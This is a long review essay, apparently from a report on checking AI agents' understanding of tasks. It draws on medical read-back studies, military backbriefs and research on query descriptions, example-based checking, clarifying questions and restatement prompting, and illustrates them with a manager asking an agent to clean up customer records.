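Hospital teams use read-backs mainly for telephone calls and emergencies. In the full form, called closed-loop communication, a doctor gives an order to a named person, who repeats it, and the doctor confirms that the repetition is right. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* (Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues, 2012) reports that two leading American health organisations recommend read-backs for medication orders given by telephone and for critical test results.

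The telephone studies give the most direct count of errors. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger et al., 2004), laboratory staff asked whoever took a call to repeat the message. The repetitions revealed 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5 per cent. That is several times the rate on the aviation tapes, perhaps because hospital staff don't have standard phrases as pilots do. The count leaves out errors that the laboratory staff failed to notice in the repetition, so it can't show what share of errors read-back catches.

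#### Evidence from observation

*Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd et al., 2014) reports on 88 simulated emergencies in which nurses and anaesthetic assistants knew facts about the patient that the anaesthetist, called in to help, did not. The researchers noted how the anaesthetist responded each time a colleague mentioned one of these facts, and later checked whether the anaesthetist knew it. Anaesthetists were about eight times as likely to know a fact when they had read it back as when they had said nothing, and about three times as likely when they had given any other spoken reply.

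The emergencies were staged, but Boyd and colleagues did not assign anyone to use read-backs. The anaesthetists may have repeated the facts they had heard most clearly or thought most important, and would have remembered those anyway. The result fits the idea that repeating helps, but attention could also explain it.

El-Shafy and colleagues (2018) faced the same difficulty in *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*. They reviewed video of 387 spoken orders from 89 emergencies involving injured children. Teams completed orders about 3.6 times as fast when someone had repeated them back. But if the nurse who repeats an order is free to act, the order will probably get done quickly whether or not the repetition helps. Speed is also only a partial measure of understanding, since a team can carry out the wrong order quickly.

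#### Evidence from a randomized trial

Walesby, Stanzani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, tested a way to teach the habit in a small randomized trial. Ten teams at a British veterinary hospital practised reviving a dog manikin in four scenarios. In six of the teams, the leader wore a blindfold during the third scenario and had to rely on what people said. In the fourth scenario, with the blindfold off, these teams completed a median of 9.5 communication loops, compared with 6.5 in the other four teams. The two groups had completed similar numbers before the blindfold was used.

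The trial shows that training can increase closed-loop communication, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't show that the extra loops caught any errors, because Walesby and colleagues didn't count errors. The two groups took about the same time to begin chest compressions and to give the first breath. Measuring a catch rate would require randomly assigning some teams to use read-backs and comparing how many wrong orders reached the patient, and none of these hospital studies did that.

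#### What staff actually do

Hospital staff use read-backs unevenly. For *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, Ryan, Williams and colleagues (2025) had an observer stand within five feet of the team leader during emergencies at an American trauma centre. Someone repeated the order aloud for 111 of 151 medication orders (74 per cent) and 13 of 21 blood orders (62 per cent). El-Shafy and colleagues had earlier found closed-loop communication for only 26 per cent of orders.

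A bigger problem was that most orders were incomplete. Only 23 of 163 medication orders, or 14 per cent, included the drug, the dose and the route (for example, into a vein). None of the 21 blood orders specified both the product and the blood type, and 11 specified neither. A doctor might just say "Hang a unit of blood." The researchers began the study after an incomplete order led to a young woman with O-negative blood receiving O-positive blood, which can endanger a later pregnancy.

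When a doctor orders "a unit of blood," a nurse who repeats those words has heard the order correctly but still has to choose which blood to give, so the repetition doesn't prevent a wrong choice. If the nurse instead replies "one unit of O-negative red cells," the doctor can object to that choice.

Hospital staff often acknowledge a message without repeating it. Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024), in *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, transcribed four real and four simulated emergencies at a Swedish hospital. In the real emergencies, confirmations were the most common kind of remark, at 17 per cent of everything said, and most were just "yes" or "OK". Across all eight cases, only about 9 per cent of confirmations were part of a closed loop, which the researchers counted only if the listener repeated some of the content.

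Closed loops were linked to 7.7 per cent of remarks in the simulations and 3.6 per cent in the real emergencies. The staff may have closed more loops in the simulations because they knew that trainers were watching. Fornander and colleagues also suggest that short answers can be sensible in a crowded room, where people can see what their colleagues are doing and too much talk gets in the way. A user can't watch an AI agent work in this way.

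People also disagree about what the procedure is. Of the 33 people who answered Walesby and colleagues' questionnaire before the exercise, 30 said they understood closed-loop communication, but only four could describe its three parts. Five thought it meant asking questions with a yes-or-no answer. In Prabhakar and colleagues' survey of surgical staff, 84 per cent agreed that read-backs would reduce errors, and 65 per cent thought their hospital already used them appropriately, although at the time it used them only for critical test results. The most common objection was lack of time, which 62 per cent of the staff considered a significant barrier.

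### Confirmation briefs and backbriefs

Pilots mostly need to receive a few numbers and fly by them, but an army officer has to work out how to carry out an order, often without being able to reach the person who gave it. Under US Army doctrine, subordinate leaders therefore do more than repeat an order. Immediately after receiving it, they give a confirmation brief, telling the commander how they understand the commander's intent, their own tasks and how those tasks fit with the work of other units. Once they have had time to plan, they give a backbrief, explaining how they will accomplish the mission.

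Suppose a commander orders a company to secure a bridge by dawn so that tanks can cross it at noon. A company leader who repeats "secure the bridge by dawn" has heard the order correctly. If the leader says in the confirmation brief that the aim is to keep the enemy from crossing, the commander can correct the purpose. Or the leader may state the purpose correctly but say in the backbrief that the company will approach by a road another unit is about to shell. The commander can then change the plan before anyone sets out.

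A read-back only checks that the receiver got the words right, whereas in a backbrief the receiver explains what they plan to do. A backbrief is much more useful for an AI agent, which gets its instructions as text and so can't mishear them. If the agent says "I will match records by email address, keep the newer one in each pair and delete the other", the manager may remember that the older records contain the signed contracts.

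This takes longer, because the agent has to do some planning before the manager can check its understanding. It also requires more work from the manager, and users sometimes approve plans that are wrong. The confirmation brief is a quicker and easier first step. An agent can say what it thinks the clean-up is for before it examines any records, and a manager can recognise a wrong purpose more easily than a faulty matching rule.

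*Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (Shattuck, 2000) describes a study of four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander issued an order to their company commanders. The researchers then presented the company commanders with developments that did not fit the original plan, and compared their decisions with what the battalion commander wanted. The decisions matched the battalion commander's intent in only 34 per cent of cases.

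The officers shared training and doctrine and usually knew each other, so they had more in common than a manager and an agent do. But the study was small, and some of the mismatches may have been reasonable choices, since battlefield decisions rarely have a single right answer. Shattuck measured how well orders convey intent and did not compare units that held backbriefs with units that didn't, so the study can't show how much a backbrief would have helped.

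It does suggest a limit to any check that covers only the expected course of a task. An agent may describe its merge exactly as the manager wants it and then find two records for the same customer with different unpaid balances. The approved plan does not cover that case, so the agent has to rely on its own understanding of the purpose. A manager can test this in advance by asking what the agent will do if two duplicates disagree. If it says it will keep the newer balance, the manager has found a misreading that neither a read-back nor an account of the normal procedure would have exposed.

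## Writing a restatement that can show a misreading

A restatement can expose a misreading only if the model would have written something different had it read the request correctly. If the model just repeats the manager's words, the restatement will be the same either way.

Software researchers apply a similar test to specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, says a specification should accept correct results and reject wrong ones. One of Lahiri's examples, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong", is for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. An empty result satisfies it even when the lists have elements in common. Similarly, "no duplicates will remain" would be true whether the agent merged the duplicates,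 deleted both copies or emptied the whole table.

The table below shows seven ways to restate the manager's request, roughly from least to most informative. As before, the manager wants the pre-2015 duplicates merged, but the agent is about to delete inactive customers.

| Form | What the agent might write | Does it expose the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | "I will clean up the old customer records before Friday's migration." | No |
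| Paraphrase | "I will get the outdated customer entries in order before the move." | Only if the new words happen to be more specific |
| Goal, assumptions and exclusions | "The aim is to migrate fewer records. I take 'old' to mean no purchase for three years and 'clean up' to mean delete. I will leave supplier records alone." | Yes |
| Plan | "I will list the customers with no purchase for three years, save a copy of the list, delete them and report the number." | Yes |
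| Back-translation | "Delete each row of the customer table where the last purchase is over three years old or the purchase date is blank." | Yes, and it shows that new customers who have yet to buy anything will go too |
| Sample result | "Rosa Lind, last order 2021: deleted. Omar Haddad, entered twice: both entries kept." | Yes |
| Rival readings | "Do you want me to delete customers with no purchase for three years, or to merge duplicate entries from before 2015?" | Yes, and it offers the right task as well |

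### From an echo to a plan

A paraphrase reveals a misreading only by luck. If the agent had written "purge" instead of "get in order", the manager would have noticed, but paraphrasing doesn't make a model choose the more specific word.

Stating assumptions removes that luck, because the agent has to give a meaning for each word that could have several. Stating exclusions is less reliable. "I will leave supplier records alone" protects the supplier records, but the manager is worried about unpaid invoices, which the agent never thought to exclude. A more useful restatement would include what else the action will affect, for example that deleting each customer will also delete that customer's invoices.

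A plan corresponds to the army's backbrief and adds the method the agent will use. The plan in the table shows the manager that the agent will save a copy of the list, though a list of names may not be enough to restore the records. But a step in a plan can still contain an unstated assumption. "List the inactive customers" sounds precise but doesn't define "inactive", so the agent still has to state its definitions.

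An agent can write any of these four forms without having prepared the action. The manager then has to trust that the agent will write a query that matches.

### Describing the prepared action

Suppose the manager has corrected the agent, which now replies, "I will remove the duplicates from the records created before 2015." The manager approves. This can still go wrong, as Lahiri shows with a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One programmer might keep a single copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4. Another might remove every number that occurs more than once, giving 1, 3, 4. If the agent's query works the second way, it will delete both of Omar Haddad's entries.

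The agent's paraphrase was a fair account of the request, but it would have been so whatever query the agent had written. A back-translation describes the query instead: "Delete every record that shares an email address with another record." The manager can see that this is wrong. A back-translation can therefore also reveal some mistakes the model makes when carrying out a task it has understood, which a restatement of the request can't do.

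#### Two queries with the same answer

Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, tested whether ordinary people can use such descriptions. Their system answers questions about Wikipedia tables using a semantic parser, a program that turns each question into several candidate queries and ranks them. Each grammar rule that the parser uses to build part of a query also has an English phrase attached, so the system assembles the description along with the query, without using the user's wording. The English is clumsy but exact, as in "maximum value in column Year where Country is Greece".

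One question asks for the last year a team played in the USL A-League, an American soccer league. Two of the candidate queries correctly return 2004. According to the descriptions, one finds the latest year in the rows for that league. The other finds the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in the "Open Cup" column, which happens to be the same year. A user who sees only "2004" cannot tell which query the system ran, and the wrong one may return a different year as soon as someone adds a row to the table.

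For the main experiment, Berant and colleagues recruited 35 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, without requiring any technical skill. Each person got 20 questions, and the group saw 405 different ones. For each question, the system showed descriptions of the parser's seven best candidates in random order and highlighted the table cells that each query used. Participants were asked to mark the correct candidate, or "None" if all seven were wrong. They chose correctly in 78.4 per cent of cases.

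The parser's first choice was correct in 260 of the 700 cases (37.1 per cent). The participants picked a correct query in 312 (44.6 per cent). They could not have exceeded 56 per cent, because none of the seven candidates was correct in the other 44 per cent of cases.

"None" was the correct answer in 308 cases. The success rate implies that participants chose it in about 237 of these and accepted a description of a wrong query in the other 71, nearly a quarter. They also rejected some correct queries. When Berant and colleagues used the parser's first choice every time a participant had marked "None", the number of correct queries rose from 312 to 341, so participants had rejected a correct query in 29 cases.

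People who saw only the descriptions took an average of 24.7 minutes to answer 20 questions, while those who also saw highlighted cells took 16.2 minutes and were equally accurate. Each group had only ten people, and the median fell less, from 20.7 to 16.6 minutes, so a few slow readers account for some of the difference. Even with highlighting, people spent about 49 seconds on each question, though they had seven descriptions to compare.

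Highlighting can't replace the description. In one of the tables, a query for values above 4 and a query for values of at least 5 but below 17 would highlight the same cells.

#### Descriptions that the user can edit

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) let users correct the description itself. They built an add-in for Excel in which the user types a request and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, writes a short program. The add-in runs the program, translates it into numbered steps in plain English, and lets the user edit and resubmit the steps. Liu and colleagues call this grounded abstraction matching, because users also learn from the steps how much detail the model needs.

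In one task, participants had to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The spreadsheet listed each game's host city and winner, and Codex sometimes counted the games played in New Orleans instead. When it did, the steps began with "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans". One participant with little programming experience recalled noticing the wrong column immediately and telling the system to use the winner column.

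Liu and colleagues intend their steps to be an instruction that would produce the same action again, rather than an account of how the system interpreted the request or an explanation of the code. They tested this by feeding the steps back to the model, and about 85 per cent of the time the new program gave the same output. In the other cases, the steps did not reliably specify the action. A user who corrects one step could then find that something else has changed, because the add-in rewrites the whole program.

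Twelve people used this version, and another 12 used one that gave general advice on how to word a request. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. But people who saw the steps were more likely to recognise that the model had done part of the job and to ask for the next part, which they did 19 times, compared with seven in the other group. The spreadsheets had only 20 to 30 rows, so both groups could check the results by eye. A manager with thousands of customer records couldn't, and might benefit more from the steps.

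*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a larger benefit with databases. Its system describes a query step by step, shows the result of each step and lets the user rewrite any step that is wrong. In the paper's hypothetical example, a researcher asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022. One step keeps only the records "where month is January", and no step mentions the year, so the researcher can see and correct both mistakes.

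Thirty university students tried SQLucid and two earlier tools, one that asked multiple-choice questions and one with menus for correcting names in the query. SQLucid's first query was right in 48 per cent of tasks, and after checking and editing, participants got 85 per cent of their completed tasks right. With the earlier tools, they completed fewer tasks and got 56 and 67 per cent of those right. In a follow-up with eight people, accuracy was 81.6 per cent with the written steps alone and only rose to 84.3 per cent when highlighting and intermediate results were added. However, Tian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three such tools gave no significant advantage over repairing queries by hand.

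All three research teams generated their descriptions with fixed rules, so the wording depended on the query and not on a model's interpretation of it. Fixed rules are harder to use for an agent that sends emails, moves files and edits a database in one task, because no set of rules covers everything it might do. If a language model writes the description instead, it may describe the intended action rather than the one it actually prepared. A back-translation also leaves out the purpose. A manager who reads "Delete each row where the last purchase is over three years old" doesn't learn why the agent chose to delete those rows.

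### Sample results and tests

Many people find it easier to judge a result than a rule. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) reports that inspecting a generated program did not give users enough confidence in it, even if they knew how to program.

The hard part is choosing a result that would reveal a mistake. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) discusses a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. On most data it gives the right answer. But in a tiny database where Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, the faulty query returns "Alice" and the correct one does not. Someone who can't read either query can still tell which answer is right.

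The APEL system looks for such databases automatically. It generates random data, keeps whatever best separates the candidate queries, and then removes records until a person can work out the answer easily. The databases it produced had about ten records in total per question, whereas the original sample databases averaged 33,295. Eleven people who could not program used APEL to choose queries for 240 questions. They were right 75 per cent of the time, the same as the database experts who had first labelled the questions, while the language model's first choice was right 59 per cent of the time.

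People sometimes pick the wrong result, so APEL doesn't rule out a query after one answer. It adjusts the probability of each query using Bayes' rule:

P(reading | answer) ∝ P(reading) × P(answer | reading)

For example, an agent might assign a probability of 0.7 that the manager wants deletion and 0.3 that they want merging. It shows the manager what each would do to Omar Haddad's two entries, and the manager picks the merged version. If the manager picks the result they want nine times out of ten, the probability of merging rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.79. If the manager picks merging again on a second example, it rises to 0.97, provided that a mistake on one example doesn't make a mistake on the other more likely. A second example may be worth the manager's time before an irreversible deletion.

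#### Confirming a test

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked programmers to confirm tests, each a sample input paired with the result the program should give. Their system, TiCoder, has a language model write several candidate programs and tests. It then picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, so that either a yes or a no from the programmer rules out a good share of them.

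In an experiment with TiCoder, 15 programmers each completed three tasks. In each task they had to find the one correct program among five, or decide that none was correct. They were right 40 per cent of the time when they saw only the programs, and 84 per cent of the time when they first marked two tests as right or wrong and TiCoder removed the programs that conflicted with their answers. They also found the work less demanding with the tests. Part of the improvement probably came from having fewer programs to judge, since TiCoder usually removed one or two of the five.

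In a third version of the task, the programmers had to supply the result themselves. They were right 64 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than with no tests. One test involved finding the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3.

Seeing a proposed answer evidently makes people more likely to agree with it, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might also have accepted a 3 if the system had proposed it. But in another task, both proposed answers were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them. Unlike APEL, TiCoder removes every program that conflicts with the user's answer, so a single wrong answer can eliminate the only correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a test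 they are unsure about.

#### What one example leaves open

A single example usually fits several rules, as *ValiAssist* (2026) points out in discussing systems that learn from demonstrations. If the agent shows Omar Haddad's two entries merged into the newer one, the manager can't tell whether the agent always keeps the newer entry or the one with the more complete address. The two queries that returned 2004 have the same problem. The agent should provide both a description, which gives the manager the rule, and an example, which shows what the rule does to a record they know.

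A restatement is much more likely to expose a disagreement if its example is a customer with an unpaid invoice, or one who joined in 2012 and placed an order last week. The manager would learn little about where the limits are from the example of a customer who last bought something in 2009 and owes nothing.

### Several readings side by side

A user who has only one meaning in mind may not notice that the agent's words allow another. *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) describes a system that shows people the alternatives. It has GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, translate the same request into a database query 50 times, groups the queries by their results, and asks the user yes-or-no questions about the features that best separate them.

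Comparing the 50 queries can reveal an ambiguity the model didn't notice, whereas the model has to notice an ambiguity before it can ask a clarifying question about it. However, if all 50 queries share the same wrong reading, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

Chan and colleagues gave 12 people who knew some SQL, the standard language for database queries, five ambiguous requests about films. The participants first said how they understood each request and then tried to find the query that matched. Four said they hadn't noticed an ambiguity until they saw the alternatives. One of them realised a request for films "lasting two hours" could mean exactly two hours or at least two hours.

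Seven of the 12 failed at least once to find their original reading but found another that satisfied them. The system never added to its initial set of queries, which several people found limiting. One kept looking for a version that displayed every column, which was rarely available. Similarly, a manager offered a choice between deleting and archiving the old records may settle for archiving and never mention merging. The agent should therefore always include "something else" as an option.

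Any menu can leave out the correct reading, but how often this happens depends on the model and the task. The seven candidates in Berant and colleagues' study included a correct query 56 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues used up to 16 candidates from a better model, and these included a correct query for 94 per cent of the questions in a simulated test.

Five of Chan and colleagues' participants found a reading they preferred to their original one, for instance because it added the film's title to the results. Correcting misreadings alone would not provide this benefit. Such changes also make the results harder to interpret, because someone who accepts a different reading may have discovered what they wanted or may just have given up looking. One participant felt they were "validating more, rather than being in control".

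### A template

The template below combines the most useful parts of these forms. The middle column shows what the agent would write if it were still planning to delete inactive customers.

| Part | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and scope | "I will permanently delete every customer whose last purchase was over three years ago." | It gives a definite meaning to "clean up" and "old". |
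| Details filled in | "You gave no cut-off date and did not name a database. I chose three years and the sales database." | The manager can't correct a guess without knowing that the agent made one. |
| Side effects | "Their invoices will be deleted too, including unpaid ones." | It reminds the manager of a limit they never mentioned. |
| Purpose | "The aim is to have fewer records to migrate." | The manager can correct a wrong purpose without understanding the technical details. |
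| Borderline examples | "Rosa Lind, last order 2021, invoice unpaid: deleted. Omar Haddad, entered twice: both entries kept." | They show what the rule does to particular records. |
| Another reading | "Or did you want me to merge duplicate entries, or do something else?" | It suggests a meaning the manager may have intended, and "yes" is not enough of an answer. |

If the agent has already prepared a query, it should base the action, side effects and examples in its restatement on that query rather than on the manager's words. The safest way to get the examples would be to run the query on a copy of the database.

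None of the studies tested these parts together, and six lines may be more than a busy manager will read. The agent can leave out the purpose if the manager has already stated it, and the line on filled-in details if it didn't fill any in. Even the shortest version should keep the action and the side effects, because those lines show what the manager could lose.

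## Whether a language model's restatement reveals its reading of the task

Even with a good template, the model may not reveal a misreading in its restatement. The share of misreadings that do appear there is s, the first part of the catch rate. A patient or pilot who misunderstands an instruction has done so before saying anything, but a language model may not have settled on a meaning before it starts to write. Its restatement can therefore influence what it does next as well as describe it.

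### How a restatement affects the work that follows

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far, including the user's instruction and its own output. It then picks a token and adds it to the text. Once the agent has written "I will permanently delete", those words are part of the input for every later step, including the steps that produce the database query.

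Suppose that an agent acting at once would delete inactive customers 60 times out of 100 and merge duplicates the other 40 times. If it first writes a specific restatement, it will say "delete" in about 60 cases and will usually then delete, though models don't always do what they have said. The restatement accurately predicts the action, partly because writing it helped cause the action. But if the agent writes a vague restatement, such as "I will clean up the old records", the odds are still about 60 to 40 when it reaches the query, because it hasn't yet decided whether to delete or merge.

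### Rephrasing a question to answer it better

Two research groups had models restate questions, mainly to get better answers. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a question that GPT-4 often got wrong, whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month. She was born in August, the eighth month, so the answer is yes. GPT-4's explanations showed that it sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. The researchers therefore prompted the model to rephrase the question before answering it, using instructions such as "Reword and elaborate on the inquiry, then provide an answer."

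Across ten tasks, GPT-4's average accuracy rose from 65.0 to 89.8 per cent. Accuracy rose from 58.1 to 84.0 per cent on questions about even months, and from 21.4 to 86.8 per cent on joining the last letters of four names. Accuracy on common-sense questions, which were mostly clear already, rose by just over one percentage point. Weaker models gained less, and two of them did slightly worse on questions about sports.

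Deng and colleagues also claim that rephrasing lets people see how a model understands a question, but their experiments measured whether the answers were right, not whether a reader could spot a misunderstanding. The even-month result suggests that a rephrased question can hide a misreading. GPT-4 probably did better because its rephrased question replaced the wrong meaning with the right one. If so, a reader of the rephrased question would have found nothing to correct and would not have learned that GPT-4 tended to misread the original.

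For the user, preventing a misreading is as good as catching one. But a correct restatement doesn't show that the model would have acted correctly without restating the instruction first. If a manager stops asking for restatements after seeing fifty correct ones in a row, any misreadings that restating had prevented could come back.

*EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) used prompts such as "Let's repeat the question and also think step by step." In one example, Kelly has five quarters and two dimes and buys a can of pop for 55 cents. Without the repetition, the model added up the coins but did not subtract the 55 cents, and answered 145 cents. With it, the model answered 90. For code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, adding the repetition to step-by-step reasoning improved results by an average of 5 per cent on numerical tasks and 13 per cent on reading comprehension.

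Word-for-word repetition also helped, raising accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 31.0 to 48.5 per cent when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning. Repetition can therefore improve the model's work without showing the user how the model understood the request. When Mekala and colleagues put a rephrased question into the prompt themselves, instead of having the model write it while answering, the results were comparable. The benefit seems to come from the extra text in the input, whoever wrote it.

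The prompt did not always help. One version lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 49.3 to 44.6 per cent, and GPT-3.5 did worse on reading comprehension with the prompt when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

It is less clear how much today's reasoning models gain from restating a question. They write out their working before they answer, so they may already restate it, which would leave less room for improvement. Some indirect evidence suggests that wording still affects their output. *RECAP* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, produced different plans depending on how another model had rewritten the user's request. *Small Language Model Helps Resolve Semantic Ambiguity of LLM Prompt* (2026) reports better results on reasoning tests when a small model first resolves the ambiguities in a prompt. In both cases a separate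 step rewrote the request, so neither result shows that a reasoning model benefits from its own restatement.

### Whether models respond to the meaning or the wording

A restatement changes the wording of an instruction and is supposed to keep its meaning. A model that is sensitive to wording may act differently on its own paraphrase than on the original, even when the user would think both mean the same thing.

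Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measure this sensitivity in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. By their definition, a model understands a user's intent if its answers stay the same when the user rewords a request with the same intent, and change when the intent changes. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they compare distributions of answers rather than single replies.

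They used GPT-4.1 to write 24 estimation questions on subjects such as travel, money and health. Each question came in 12 versions with different details, which they counted as different intents. A question about tax, for instance, might give a different income. To get ten wordings of each question, they translated it through a chain of languages and back into English, and then checked that the meaning had survived. Five Llama and Gemma models answered every prompt about 25 times, giving nearly 1.8 million answers in all. Kunievsky and Evans then divided the variation in each model's answers into three shares:

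share due to intent + share due to wording + remainder = 1

The remainder is the variation among answers to exactly the same prompt. Intent accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the two small Llama models and about 50 per cent in the three larger models. The small models' answers varied mostly at random. The larger models responded more to intent, but also more to wording.

These percentages are not rates of misreading, because estimation questions have no single right answer and some random variation is reasonable. The five models are also fairly small, and Kunievsky and Evans leave reasoning models to later work. The definition also tests for consistency, not correctness. If an agent took "old" to mean three years without a purchase in every wording of the manager's request, it would look consistent even though the manager meant records from before 2015.

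Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, come closer to measuring misreadings. They study systems in which one model passes a task to another. To check how the receiving model read the message, they show it a short list containing the intended task in different words, several similar tasks and the option "none of these". The model picks the best match, and they repeat the question six times in separate calls. In another run, the model carries out the task without seeing the list. Using a separate run keeps the question from influencing the work and helps distinguish models that misunderstood the task from models that understood it but did it badly.

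Misreadings were uncommon, but some models misread the same messages 4 to 13 times as often as others. One model's restatement is therefore weak evidence of how a different model will read the instruction. In products where one model talks to the user and others do the work, it is safest for the model that will act to write the restatement, or at least to receive the approved restatement as its instruction.

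Yang and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a message prevents misreadings. They told the rewriting model what the sender intended and which features of the wording tended to cause trouble. Its versions led to 44 per cent fewer misreadings than the original messages and 40 per cent fewer than a generic rewrite. These figures imply that the generic rewrite prevented only about 7 per cent of misreadings (1 − 0.56/0.60). An agent restating a manager's request is at a disadvantage compared with Yang's rewriting model, because nobody has told it what the manager intended.

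### How a misreading stays hidden

#### The ambiguous word is still there

An echo or a loose paraphrase repeats the ambiguity of the request. A chatbot can keep up a conversation this way without understanding anything. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) describes Eliza, a 1960s program that mostly turned people's statements into questions. Its inventor's secretary reportedly came to believe she was having meaningful discussions with it.

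Asking a model to state its assumptions helps only if it can recognise an ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked only to answer the questions, they nearly always picked one meaning and answered that. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

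The models could therefore recognise many ambiguities that they did not mention unprompted. A request for a restatement should explicitly ask for ambiguities, although this will also produce some false alarms, since most of the models called many clear questions ambiguous. Compared with people, the models seldom attributed an ambiguity to scope, meaning how much a question covers, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" This weakness matters for the manager, who needs to check scope before a deletion.

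Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more likely to treat a question as clear and less likely to ask about it. An agent that has just read many company documents may be similarly overconfident.

Su and Cardie tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and older models. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports on four newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These four models found nearly all the imprecise definitions and inconsistent facts that the researchers had planted, but their results varied more on other kinds of ambiguity. The test was easier than real work because the researchers listed the possible types of ambiguity and told the models to find exactly three.

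#### A guess looks like a fact

If the agent makes up a limit and writes "I will delete customers who have passed the three-year limit", the manager may assume that the company has such a limit.

Recent models still often guess what an ambiguous request means. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ambiguous requests without warning them of the ambiguity. A request about senior employees, for instance, could refer to age, rank or length of service. A simulated user had one meaning in mind and corrected the model when it chose another. The models usually answered at once, and made 0.8 to 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation. Depending on the type of task, only 19 to 38 per cent of conversations were free of both wrong assumptions and needless questions.

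These figures look worse than they are because Dutta and colleagues tested every meaning of every request, so a model that always chose the same sensible meaning would be wrong most of the time. Their 1,142 general knowledge questions, for example, had 3,649 meanings between them, so choosing one meaning for each question would match the user 31 per cent of the time (1,142 / 3,649). Claude completed 30.5 per cent of conversations without a fault, and GPT-5.4 completed 31.8 per cent. A more capable model could hardly do better, because nothing in the question shows which meaning this user has in mind.

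Mitra and colleagues built 810 artificial conversations between a user and a chat agent to test what happens when one model condenses a conversation into a single statement of intent before another model plans the work. In one conversation, the user asks for an Italian restaurant, the agent asks whether they want pasta or pizza, and the user chooses Mexican food instead. When the planning model worked from the raw conversation, its plan still included searches for pizza and pasta.

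Mitra and colleagues used a sample of the conversations to compare three inputs for the planner: the raw text, an ordinary summary, and a guided rewrite that followed instructions to find the user's latest goals and leave out distractions. People judged which of two plans served the user better. Plans based on the guided rewrite won 31.9 per cent of their comparisons, tied 59.5 per cent and lost 8.6 per cent. Their advantage was largest when the user had changed their mind, where they won 50.0 per cent and lost 4.8 per cent. In a separate test against the raw text, the advantage also grew with the length of the conversation.

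The guided rewrite helped much less when the user had left out details, winning 17.5 per cent of comparisons and tying 75 per cent. Some of these conversations contained what Mitra and colleagues call fake intent shifts, in which the user seems to make a new request but is refining the old one. The rewriting model sometimes treated these as new requests and discarded part of what the user wanted.

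It was also instructed to make reasonable assumptions about anything the user hadn't specified. That is sensible if the planner can't ask questions, but it would be harmful in a restatement check, because the result reads as though the user had specified everything. An agent that restates a long conversation should separate what the user said from what it has added, and mention any earlier request that it believes the user has dropped.

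#### The restatement is too general

A paraphrase can be accurate and still leave out an important detail. Wahle points out that "my chihuahua is sick" and "my dog is sick" say much the same thing when the speaker has one dog. But the second sentence omits the breed, which may matter to someone who dislikes chihuahuas but likes other dogs. "I will remove outdated entries" is a fair summary of several tasks, including some that a manager would not approve.

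Summaries are especially prone to this. When the user had changed their mind, plans based on the ordinary summary won 2.4 per cent of their comparisons and lost 50 per cent, worse than plans based on the raw conversation. Mitra and colleagues explain that unguided summaries often leave out important details of a request. Even omitting one word can matter, as Wahle shows by removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do". If a manager writes "do not touch the supplier records" and the agent's summary doesn't mention suppliers, the manager can't tell whether the agent has understood the limit or lost it.

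#### The choice comes up later

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent must add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to an existing spreadsheet, using data from Google Scholar. The instruction leaves some details unclear. The spreadsheet has six columns, and Google Scholar gives citation counts both for all years and for recent years only. The last column needs a link to a PDF of LeCun's most cited work, which the agent could take from more than one place.

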